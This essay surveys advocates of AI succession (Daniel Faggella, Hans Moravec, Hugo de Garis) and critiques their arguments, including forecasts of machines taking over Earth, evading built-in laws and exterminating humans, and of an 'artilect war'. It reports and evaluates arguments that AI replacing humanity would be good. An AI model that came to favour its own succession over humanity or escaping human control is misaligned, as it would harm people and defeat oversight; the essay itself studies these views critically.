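# Daniel Faggella and earlier advocates of AI succession: Moravec, de Garis and Sutton

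## Daniel Faggella: what makes a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a market research firm that tracks how large companies use AI. He also hosts *The Trajectory*, a podcast about what should come after humanity. His central idea is the "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. (A posthuman is a machine or altered human whose capacities are no longer human.) Faggella sees creating such a being as the purpose of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work.

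Before Faggella, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the computer scientist Richard Sutton each argued or predicted that machines would take humanity's place. Faggella asks which machines would deserve that place and what people should agree on before anyone builds one.

Faggella comes to these questions from business. According to the technology journalist John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he has interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders, mostly about practical matters such as where a bank can use AI. He takes up the larger questions on his podcast, *The Trajectory*. In its second series, Worthy Successor, he asks guests which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The podcast's guests have included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, and Sutton. Not all guests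 share Faggella's outlook. In the series' thirty-fourth episode, released in September 2026, the philosopher David Pearce argued that humanity's overriding duty is to phase out suffering throughout the living world. Faggella was explaining the idea of a worthy successor to other people's audiences by May 2024, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, released the podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), which includes a segment on it.

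He has also hosted two symposia. The first, in June 2025, brought guests to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss the "posthuman transition". Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream*, a Futurism article that draws on a WIRED report, quotes a LinkedIn post in which Faggella described the guests as founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". He was describing his own event, so he may have overstated the guests' importance. He held it because, in his view, people at the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity and do not talk about it.

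The second was invitation-only and took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for saying so there. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because the machines had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

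### What "successionism" means

These views are usually called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Samuel, writing in Vox, uses the word in a stronger sense, for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to restrain it or even to align it with human values, and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct as a result.

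The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term spares too many people from criticism. Many technologists who reject AI successionism also want posthumans to displace the biological species soon. They only insist that the posthumans be transformed versions of themselves, people who have merged with machines or copied their minds into computers. Torres has a point, since the biological species disappears either way. But the two camps disagree about whether our successors must be continuous with anyone now alive, and Faggella stands out for thinking that this hardly matters.

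*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, argues that they appeal to people because AI and its risks are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. Faggella makes a similar charge against people who expect human life to continue much as it is. He told Koetsier that most of the executives he meets picture their children taking the grandchildren to the family lake house in twenty years' time. He thinks they cannot bear to consider anything else. Each side therefore accuses the other of believing what is comforting, but neither explanation, even if correct, bears on whether succession would be good.

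### The flame and the torch

Faggella makes his case in an essay, "A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI", and repeats parts of it in interviews and talks. The case begins with natural history. Humanity, he told Koetsier, came from fish with legs, and before that from simple cells and "wiggling amino acids". A human life contains far more richness than anything at the start of that process. He added that there is presumably as much richness above us as there is between the amino acid and us. His claim about the past is hard to dispute, but his claim about what lies above us is a guess, as he acknowledges by saying "presumably".

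Next comes a moral step. If a person matters more than a microbe because a person's life is richer, then membership of the human species was never what counted, and a being with a far richer life than ours would matter more than we do. Faggella put this to the New York audience as a choice, which Vox reports: people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", or they could ask "the cosmic questions". (Human cells carry 23 pairs, but the point survives the correction.)

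Faggella extended the argument by comparing humanity to a torch. The flame is consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it now but may not be the best possible carrier. If AI could take the flame much further, and produce kinds of bliss and value that nobody has yet imagined, he argued that people should let it. AGI would then have a larger purpose than serving people, which is to carry the flame next. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella used a similar image on a TechTarget podcast, where he described a posthuman intelligence that populates galaxies and perhaps escapes into other dimensions.

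The ladder leaves out that people, unlike amino acids when cells came along, have a great deal to lose and can see the change coming. The torch doesn't explain why humanity would end, since one torch can light another without going out. That part of Faggella's thinking comes from a forecast. He told the same podcast that humanity would most likely be "attenuated" not long after AGI arrived. "The bigger question is how do we fade out?" he said, adding that he did not expect people to have much control over it.

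Faggella predicts that humanity will fade and argues that a worthy successor would be a good thing. A reader can accept either claim without the other, by sharing his moral view but expecting people to keep control of AGI indefinitely, or by expecting humanity to fade and finding nothing good in it. The prediction gives Faggella's moral argument much of its urgency, because if humans will be replaced regardless, the quality of whatever replaces them is the main thing left to influence.

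His hopes for humans themselves are modest. He called merging with the machines and living on among "God-like intelligences" a lovely vision, but he doubts that such a merger is realistic or warranted. He told Koetsier that goldfinches and roly-poly bugs get no vote on criminal law or the routing of sewers, and that he could not see what his own mind would contribute to computers the size of planets. The best he could hope for was charity from the great intelligence, which might copy human minds into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and let them live through a trillion years of bliss, which might take six hours of Earth time, until it found a more productive use for the cube.

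### Two traits

Faggella has defined the worthy successor in more than one way. Under the definition at the head of this section, a successor is worthy if you would gladly let it decide. Sutner quotes another definition from his writing, in which the successor exceeds all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other three, as if a sufficiently able and durable machine would come to matter more simply by being able and durable.

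Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to keep adding to what he calls potentia, so intelligence alone would not be enough.

He says he takes the second word from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, so this is one of the few influences on him that we don't have to guess. He told Koetsier that he reads very little fiction and draws most of his ideas from the distant past and from talking to people who run AI at large companies. Spinoza had two Latin terms for power. *Power*, a scholarly entry on Spinoza's thought, explains potentia as causal efficacy or "power of acting", and contrasts it with potestas, which Spinoza used for political power. Faggella uses both terms in the title of an essay on governing AGI.

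Faggella uses "potentia" to mean the powers by which a living thing persists and acts, such as eyesight, language or mathematics. Evolution has kept producing new ones, and he wants a successor that goes on doing so across the galaxy. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view and now argues against it, takes potentia to be roughly "the spark of life". That phrase makes potentia sound needlessly mystical, and it suggests a single thing that a creature either has or lacks. Potentia comes in many kinds and can grow, and Faggella cares about that growth.

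A hypothetical case, which is not Faggella's own, shows why he needs both traits. Suppose a machine outcompetes humanity at everything but feels nothing. It designs its own chips, digs its own mines, sends copies of itself to other stars and keeps discovering physics that no person could follow. People gradually lose out to it in competition, and after a few centuries none are left. Throughout this time the machine has no experiences, pleasant or otherwise, and nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it.

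This unfeeling machine has abundant potentia and easily surpasses humanity in capability, intelligence and survival. Faggella would still have to reject it if the flame is consciousness, because the machine would spread across the galaxy without it. The comparative definition is therefore incomplete when read literally. If moral value simply followed from the other three qualities, the machine would qualify as a worthy successor. A more charitable reading is that greater powers create greater moral value in a being that feels, which requires consciousness from the start.

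The opposite failure is a being that feels a great deal but never grows. The minds in Faggella's sugar cube come close to this. They enjoy more happiness than all of human history has contained, but he assumes the great intelligence will eventually want the hardware back, and he does not object. He seems to think endless bliss is a fine way for humans to end but a poor goal for life as a whole.

Consciousness is much the harder of the two traits to check. An observer can watch a machine acquire new powers, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. As a partial answer, Faggella suggested to Koetsier that devices linking brains to computers may be part of how people reach AGI, and that staying close to the neurons might help to ensure that the result is "in some degree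 conscious or sentient". He put this forward as a possibility, and it is a weak basis for deciding a civilisation's future. The difficulty of checking for consciousness also creates a problem for him, because companies racing each other will favour the trait they can measure, and are therefore quite likely to produce something like the unfeeling machine.

### Successions to avoid

Faggella worries about the race. He sorts opinions about the future of AI with a three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, which he presented at a conference in Panama City in 2024 and later discussed with Wood and Chace on *London Futurists*. One axis is the destination. Preservationists want a ban on anything that goes beyond the human, progressionists accept enhanced brains and strong AI so long as humanity stays at the centre, and ascensionists hope that intelligence will rise past humanity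 altogether. The other axis is the method, which ranges from strict control through international collaboration to no regulation.

He placed himself at collaborative ascension but added that it might make sense to stay in collaborative progression for a while. The qualification separates him from the accelerationists, who want advanced AI as fast as possible. He told Koetsier that a worthy successor will not come automatically, and that nobody should expect to take the first thing that "smells like strong AI", run it on an enormous number of chips and see value flourish across the galaxy. By Faggella's account, Bengio also doubts that the winner of an arms race would bring about such flourishing. But Bengio would keep some core of human values in place and let any ascension happen much more gradually.

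*AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a conversation that the writer Robert Wright recorded with Faggella in January 2026, discusses whether Faggella is a successionist and how successionism differs from accelerationism. On the broad definition he plainly is one, since he considers ascension "the great moral good". Samuel's stronger definition fits him less well, because he wants forethought about what the successor will be like, which is a kind of alignment, though to a standard other than human welfare. He would also reject several successions that a less selective successionist might accept: a machine that feels nothing, whatever a reckless race happens to produce, and a handover in which humanity's exit is cruel.

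### Valuable to whom?

Samuel raises a fundamental objection in Vox. Successionists say that humanity should make way for something more valuable, but they skip the question of to whom it would be more valuable. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, not a judgment from "some cosmic vantage point", and that humans are valuable to humans. If that is right, there is no one to make a ranking that puts amino acids at the bottom, people in the middle and planet-sized minds at the top. Samuel does not conclude that the species must stay as it is, and agrees with the successionists that nobody should expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years.

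Faggella's best reply predates the article. He gave it while describing to Koetsier his disagreement with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and friend, who holds that posthuman value does not count. What matters to Yampolskiy is the continuation of his own consciousness and of his children's line. A being as far above us as we are above earthworms, with experiences vastly beyond ours, would count for nothing in his view because it was not a hominid. Faggella finds that arbitrary, and his two traits explain why. A conscious successor is someone whose life would be valuable to it, so it counts under Samuel's own principle. An unfeeling machine does not, because its existence is good for nobody, and Samuel and Faggella ought to agree on that case.

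Faggella could also argue that if "valuable to us" were a complete answer, a superintelligence could give the same answer, and humans would have no grounds to object.

Still, the reply shows only that a conscious successor would deserve moral consideration once it existed. It does not give people who exist now a reason to create it, much less to give up their place to it, and never building it would not wrong it. Faggella's preference test might fill the gap, because it identifies someone who values the successor, namely the person who would *gladly* let it decide. Many people in the New York room fit that description, but Samuel thinks the average person would find the idea repugnant, and the torch argument gives that person no reason to be glad.

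## Hans Moravec: machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec thought people had reason to be glad that machines would succeed them, because the machines would be their children. When he published *Mind Children* in 1988, he ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and he knew how far machines still had to go. He told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, that the robot he had worked on for most of the 1970s needed five hours to travel 90 feet and reached its destination only three times out of four. He still expected robots to match human intelligence within about forty years, and he returned to the forecast in a second book, *Robot*, in 1999.

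### Culture without bodies

Moravec explained in *The Universal Robot* (1991), a short restatement of his case, that humans inherit in two ways. Genes pass on biological traits, while culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Culture evolves much faster because natural selection needs a new body for every experiment, while a brain can learn without one and people can teach each other what they learn. Moravec (1989) claimed in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, that technology was rediscovering in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

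Moravec argued that culture would no longer need human bodies to carry it once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. It would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA would "find itself out of a job", as he wrote in *Mind Children* (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*). Another passage in the same collection describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

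Moravec regarded this as good news because the machines that took over would be our descendants. He expected them to learn our skills, share our goals and be shaped by our values, so he called them "the children of our minds". Parents usually hope their children will go further than they did. When Platt brought up humanity's demise, Moravec replied that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and no more our extinction than any new generation is the extinction of the one before.

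### Ten trillion operations a second

Moravec dated the handover by estimating how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because computer vision programs already did a similar job of detecting edges and motion. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and a program needed at least 100 instructions to compute each one, which makes a billion instructions a second. To scale up to the whole brain, he could multiply by 1,000, based on the number of neurons, or by 100,000, based on volume. He compromised on 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second.

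The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. If that continued, a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

For *Robot* he scaled up by volume alone, which raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations a second. The date hardly moved, because computing costs had begun to fall faster. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, still expected a $1,000 machine to reach the new figure by about 2030. He also recalled that in the 1970s he had put the brain at only a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might get there in ten years. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he answered "Patience" when asked whether human-level robots would stay forty years away for ever, like fusion power.

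The compromise factor was plainly a guess, but an error in it would have changed the forecast little. With growth of a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold error in the brain's power shifts the date by less than seven years. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions drafted with the help of AI models, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate". Gwern also points out that Moravec mostly estimated the computing needed to run a mind, whereas modern AI often uses enormous amounts of computing to train one.

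His predictions about software were less successful. In 1989 he thought artificial neural networks were best at simple learning of the kind slugs do. He thought they might eventually solve the whole problem, but he expected faster progress from robotics. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) describes an interview he gave that year, aged 77, after nearly two decades of public silence. He considered AI broadly on the track he had predicted. But he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people wrote for particular functions, and had not foreseen networks that learn their abilities from data.

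### Getting the mind out of the brain

Moravec thought a long life would be a poor one if he spent it staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines while they explained their discoveries in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, since a superhuman made of protein would be only "a second-rate kind of robot". He preferred uploading, or copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, and described how an operation to do this might go.

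In Moravec's scenario, the patient is awake, with only the skull numbed. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain, scans the top few millimetres and writes a program that behaves like that layer. The patient can press a button to make the program's signals override those of the original tissue, and release it to return control to the tissue. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new body of the style and colour they chose.

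The patient never notices a loss, so Moravec infers that the patient has survived. This assumes pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern of mental activity and survives as long as that pattern is preserved, whether in neurons or in anything else.

Pressing the button can't establish that the patient's experience survives, because the program reproduces the old tissue's signals by design. The patient would still report that nothing had changed even if experience depended on living neurons and was slowly fading. Also, if the surgeon built the whole program but left the brain alone, there would be two people, and the original would probably not agree to die just because the copy was fine. Moravec accepts that there could be two or more versions of you, each thinking and feeling, which is consistent but makes survival much stranger than the patient hoped.

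In Moravec's account, uploaded people would trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of a separate person would lose its present meaning. Faggella doubts that he himself would have anything to contribute, whereas Moravec includes everyone, though they would not remain themselves for very long.

### A pension for the human race

Moravec had a fairly detailed plan for the people left behind. In his essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to take over nearly all paid work. He proposed taxing the robot companies and paying the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

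Only humans would vote, and their main political task would be to protect the pension. They would control the companies partly through punishment but mostly through software. Every corporate mind would have the law built into its motives, including human rights and anti-trust provisions, so that it would have no wish to cheat. "Police" clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, and the anti-trust clauses would break up any company that grew too large. Moravec conceded that the machines might interpret their laws creatively and that the laws would take time to tune. He also expected companies to study their customers' psychology and steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", which he seems to have regarded as ordinary marketing.

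People could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go beyond them, for example by becoming a robot, would have to give up their vote, income and right to live on Earth in return for a severance payment large enough to set up home in space. Moravec called these people Exes, and also used the word for robot companies whose parent firms had failed and left them on their own in space.

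The plan breaks down in space. With no voters or taxes nearby, the companies' built-in laws would seldom apply and would weaken as the machines redesigned themselves. Competition there would also make the machines far more capable than anything on Earth. When Platt objected that the system looked unstable, Moravec agreed: "It is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, which he called the most important thing humanity would ever do. He still didn't expect humanity to last long once the machines in space took an interest in Earth. The takeover would be "swift and painless", and the machines might later re-create human civilisation in simulation, out of curiosity about their origins.

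Moravec planned for a generous transition, but his plan covers machines that already exist. He did not ask for an agreement on whether to build them. Customers would decide that by choosing whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious. He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Faggella also doubts that people will have much control over how humanity fades, but he wants coordination before anyone builds a successor, which individual household purchases would not provide.

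### Can descent carry the weight?

Moravec argues that machines may inherit humanity's place because they are its descendants. Faggella's standard is whether they are conscious and keep acquiring new powers. An intelligence from another galaxy could meet that standard, but Moravec's family argument would give people no reason to step aside for it, because it did not come from humanity.

Samuel asks to whom a successor would be valuable. Faggella's argument lacks an easy answer, but if the successor is our child, it would be valuable to us, because parents care about their own children and not simply about whichever beings have the richest lives.

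The moral force of Moravec's comparison depends mostly on his further claim that the machines will share our goals, and descent matters mainly as evidence for that claim. Human parents forgive a great deal in a child they have raised, but few would give their house to a child who planned to evict them. Descent alone is also too broad a criterion, because people invented nerve gas and computer viruses, and nobody thinks those have a claim on the future.

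His own forecast weakens that evidence. He expected Darwinian selection to remain "the final arbiter" among the Exes, and thought basic decency would survive because immortal beings who trade with one another need good reputations. That gives the Exes a reason to be honest with each other, but it does much less for biological humans, who would have little to trade. According to Huxiu, he now says that people cannot fully control neural networks because nobody writes their abilities into them, and he accepts that the story may end in an Oedipal conflict, named after the Greek king who killed his father. He still thinks humanity will have to make way for the machines, and he sees no evil in that.

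Neural networks support Moravec's view in one respect, because a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing has absorbed more of our culture than any hand-written program. The researcher at Faggella's New York symposium who thought the human spirit would live on in such machines relied on much the same idea. But human writing records cruelty as fully as kindness, and a machine can learn what people value without sharing those values.

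Defining humanity's children by descent would also include a machine that outcompetes humans at everything and experiences nothing, because people built it and it carries their culture forward. Moravec avoids this problem by expecting consciousness to develop along with competence. In *Mind Children* he saw the beginnings of awareness in robots' internal models of the world, and believed it would grow into consciousness comparable with ours. He told Platt that a robot might say "I don't like to bump into things" as a compact way of reporting that collisions trigger a negative signal inside it. He asked how anyone could prove that such a machine was not conscious if it seemed conscious and said it was.

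Perhaps nobody could prove whether a machine was conscious, but Moravec's position depends on its being so. If he is wrong, humanity's heirs will feel nothing and every uploaded patient will have died. If he is right, there is a moral problem with his plan for robots to support humans in retirement, because he had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role, which is an odd thing to want for machines he considered humanity's children.

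### Replaced or transformed

Moravec's work contains both routes that Torres distinguishes, displacement by new beings (the robots that take over culture) and transformation of existing people into posthumans (the patient uploaded into a new body). He treated the difference as partly a matter of perspective. *The Universal Robot* opens by predicting that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself "into something quite new", depending on your point of view.

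The difference matters enormously to an individual, who dies on one route but, if pattern identity is true, survives on the other. It may matter less to the species. Torres argues that posthumans of either kind would have no reason to keep biological humans around for long, and Moravec's own forecast for the humans retired on Earth suggests the same.

Truthdig's essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* groups Moravec with those who would let machines take over and also calls him an early transhumanist. The essay, which opposes all such views, quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec "cheerfully concludes" that humanity will not outlast the century.

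### The book's influence

That tone made him enemies early on. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's ideas. The ideas spread anyway. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec and his populariser, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, with setting the main direction of what they call Apocalyptic AI, a movement that borrows its structure from Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. The match is close in places, since Moravec too predicts a paradise on Earth followed by the overthrow of biological life.

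Moravec's term "mind children" is still in use. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) begins at a Silicon Valley dinner party. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their consciousnesses instead.

Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1991 and again in 1993, decades before Faggella explained his own version on podcasts. It is unclear whether Faggella took anything from Moravec. He does not appear to have cited Moravec for either the phrase or the argument, and two people could easily arrive at such an ordinary phrase separately.

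## Hugo de Garis: a predicted war over building superior machines

Moravec expected people to bring about their successors by buying household robots. Hugo de Garis thought the same robots would lead to a war. De Garis is a computer scientist who trained in mathematics and theoretical physics and later worked on artificial brains. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, a 1989 article for *AI Magazine*, he predicted that the question of which species should dominate the planet would take over twenty-first-century politics, and he pleaded for a world conference on it. He developed the prediction in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and later condensed it into a short paper of the same title. An artilect, from "artificial intellect", is a machine vastly more intelligent than any human.

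When de Garis wrote the paper, he was directing the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, a four-year attempt to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural network modules. He acknowledged that researchers like him were creating the problem.

### The physics of an artilect

De Garis started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Extending the trend, he expected a single atom to store one bit of information by about 2020. A handheld object would then store about a trillion trillion bits. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second.

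De Garis estimated the brain's speed at 10¹⁶ bits a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection. That would make the handheld artilect a trillion trillion times faster than a person. Ordinary chips give off heat when they discard information, and he thought the heat would make circuits this dense explode, so he relied on reversible computing, which discards none. Without that heat, there would be no limit on size either, and an asteroid-sized artilect could reach 10⁵² bits a second.

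These figures describe what matter might allow. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and 2020 passed without one. But the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If the brain were a thousand times faster than de Garis estimated and the artilect a million times slower, the artilect would still be a quadrillion times faster than the brain.

Speed alone does not make a machine intelligent. De Garis pointed out that the best supercomputers of his day nearly matched his estimate of the brain's processing speed but were not at all clever. He expected neuroscience to supply the knowledge needed to make machines intelligent, once molecular-scale robots could explore the brain's circuits. Developers have since made much progress by training neural networks on data instead, so people are already arguing about superior machines without the technology he thought would provoke the argument.

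De Garis called the argument the "species dominance" debate. He expected that as robots grew more useful each year, their owners would begin to ask whether the machines would overtake them, and whether there should be an upper limit on artificial intelligence. He thought the debate would divide the world, as the question of who should own capital had in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

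The Cosmists want to build artilects. They think human preoccupations look pathetic when a person lives for about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, de Garis describes Cosmism as a religion that is compatible with modern science and aims to create the next rung on the ladder of dominant species. Faggella's ladder of minds is very similar. The Cosmists also think nobody could stop the project, because curiosity is in our genes, the artificial brain industry will be the largest in the world, and neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry can let the other get ahead.

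The Terrans, named after the Latin for earth, oppose building artilects because the machines might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. De Garis expected artilects to be too complicated to design by hand. Engineers would instead breed them with genetic algorithms, programs that generate many variants and keep the best, so nobody could predict how the artilects would behave or rule out extermination in advance. The Terrans' best argument is that a Cosmist who builds an artilect risks the lives of everyone else, including people who did not consent.

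Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves rather than just observe them, and some hope to end the dispute by having all of humanity do the same. De Garis told Vice in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis* that Terrans would not accept this. He argued that a grain of sand that computed with every atom would outperform the human brain perhaps a billionfold, so a baby with one added to its brain would no longer be human. Terran parents would be horrified to see their children become so alien, and would regard Cyborgists as Cosmists.

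Much of de Garis's account is forecast, including the claims that artilects are possible, that industry and armies will want them, and that they might turn on us. Whether the grandeur of a galaxy full of artilects could justify the risk to billions of people is a value judgement, and so is the Terrans' claim that nobody may impose that risk on others. The Cosmists' claim that the project is unstoppable is also a forecast, and would not support their moral case even if it were true.

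### Why the Terrans strike first

De Garis expected the debate to produce political parties, then assassinations of chief executives and arson at robot factories. He thought the Terrans would have to act while their opponents were still human, because humans would lose any fight against artilects or advanced cyborgs. They would seize the world government he expected by mid-century and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgists, accepting millions of deaths to save billions of lives. But the Cosmists could foresee this and would have armed themselves in advance.

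De Garis dated the war to the second half of the 21st century, according to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, and predicted "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths. He reached that figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. By those figures, the toll rose 50- to 100-fold in about 130 years. Another rise of the same size would bring it to between 2.5 and 10 billion by the 2070s.

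Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and the upper end of that range exceeds the number of people now alive. The graph can show at most how deadly a great war would be, and it is not evidence that one will happen. The same growth in killing power has given governments a strong reason not to fight, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

De Garis does not fully belong to any of the camps he describes. He was awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the war he expected over them. In 2000 he said he was glad to be alive then, because he would die peacefully in his bed, but that he feared for his grandchildren. He has not made up his mind since. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a recent ninety-minute interview in which he still admires the cosmic grandeur of posthuman intelligence and recognises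 the danger. Current AI systems impress him so much that he regards them as something close to intellectual company, but he doubts that people can be sure of keeping control of machines that go on improving themselves.

### From division to war

The weakest step in the forecast is the one from political division to war. De Garis's evidence for the division is a vote he held at the end of his talks on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. The result was usually between 50-50 and 60-40, in either direction. He concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter. Yet he also noticed that most voters were, like him, highly ambivalent. Ambivalent people will split evenly if made to choose, so the vote doesn't show that there are two camps ready to kill each other. People who attend a talk on artilects are also not a representative sample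 of humanity.

In *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (2012), Benjamin Abbott discusses the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco, who was confident that Cosmists would not start the war because he thought education and civilisation were making the human race "gentler and more compassionate". Abbott objects that Prisco is relying on a familiar story about progress. Even if Prisco is right about the Cosmists, that does not answer de Garis, who expects the Terrans to strike first.

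In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to an online discussion list, Hal Finney (1997) compared de Garis with Moravec. Both imagined the superior machines leaving Earth, and Moravec thought the separation would keep the peace for a time. But Terrans would let the Cosmists go only if they trusted the artilects to stay away, and Moravec expected the machines in space to come back for the Earth eventually.

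A first strike makes sense to a Terran only if nothing milder would work. A Terran movement strong enough to take over a world government could presumably also ban artilects, close factories and inspect laboratories. It would not need to exterminate anyone unless artilects became so easy to build that a few people could make one in secret. De Garis's comparison with the struggle over capital also weakens his prediction. Communists and capitalists fought wars in several countries, but the two superpowers never fought the all-out war they spent decades preparing for, and they signed treaties limiting their weapons despite disagreeing about nearly everything else.

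De Garis's point about defence ministries suggests that a war between rival builders is more likely than the one he predicted. If the American and Chinese militaries are both determined to have artilects, then both governments are on the Cosmist side. Faggella fears a war between builders more than one between Cosmists and their opponents.

### "We unite or we fight"

Faggella knew de Garis's forecast well. He interviewed him for the AI Futures series of Emerj's podcast, in a forty-two-minute episode titled *AGI and International Conflict and Coordination*, released on 12 September 2020. Emerj's description lists the topics as conflict over technology, the problem of controlling AI, human relationships with superintelligent machines and "possible forms of effective AI governance". Faggella also cites "Gigadeath" as an example of how a war over AI could threaten human existence in *The International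 Governance of AI*, an essay he wrote after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. By his own account, however, he had been calling for global discussion of posthuman futures since 2013, so his concern may not have come from de Garis.

The essay assumes that people act in their own interest and that nations will therefore race for any powerful technology unless something prevents them. Faggella expected very powerful AI and brain enhancement to become viable between about 2040 and 2060. He thought the United States and China would by default compete to develop them, each seeking "unassailable relative power" while trying to look benevolent. He summarized the choice as "We unite or we fight."

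To avoid the fight, he proposed a global governance structure for steering and transparency. Steering means keeping an up-to-date map of the futures humanity might move towards and building public and political support for the better ones. Transparency means setting standards for lawful development, backed by a global task force that could detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and recklessness. He thought the structure would have to be far more complex than the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

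Governments, companies and citizens would steer by working backwards from very distant goals. After settling on those goals, they would decide which situations would be acceptable in 100 to 200 years and which in 20 to 60. They would then work out the policies needed now and who should carry them out. Faggella also recommended gentler measures, such as real-time translation, student exchanges and more democracies, on the theory that people who talk and trade with each other are less willing to fight.

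This is a good deal of central power, and he doesn't say what the task force could do to a country that refused to open its laboratories. He does warn that tyrannical governments could turn international bodies into tools of propaganda or espionage. The Trajectory's *Benjamin Bratton* episode recommends another of his essays, "Potentia and Potestas: Achieving The Goldilocks Zone of AGI Governance". The title suggests that he wants enough political power (potestas) to stop a reckless race but not so much that it stifles the growth of new abilities (potentia). That fits the collaborative method he chose on his grid, whereas Richard Sutton objects to central control altogether.

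Faggella acknowledged that his plan might fail. He wrote that agreement on distant goals was "probably impossible", that bureaucracies would be too slow, and that united governance might require a war first, which humanity might not survive. He also conceded that uncontrolled competition might produce a more capable AI, better able to survive and spread through the galaxy. That admission is awkward because someone who wants intelligence to rise past humanity could take it as a reason to let the competition continue. Faggella can answer that competition selects for power and might produce an AI without consciousness, which he insisted a worthy successor must have. He closed the essay with the story that Alexander the Great, on his deathbed, left his kingdom "to the strongest", and he thought Alexander was right.

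### A question for everyone

Faggella is preparing for what he calls the "political singularity". London Futurists, a podcast on which he discussed it, defines this as the time when the public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so, under what conditions. De Garis predicted almost the same thing in 1989. Given the interview, Faggella may have taken the idea from him, but the similarity alone can't prove it.

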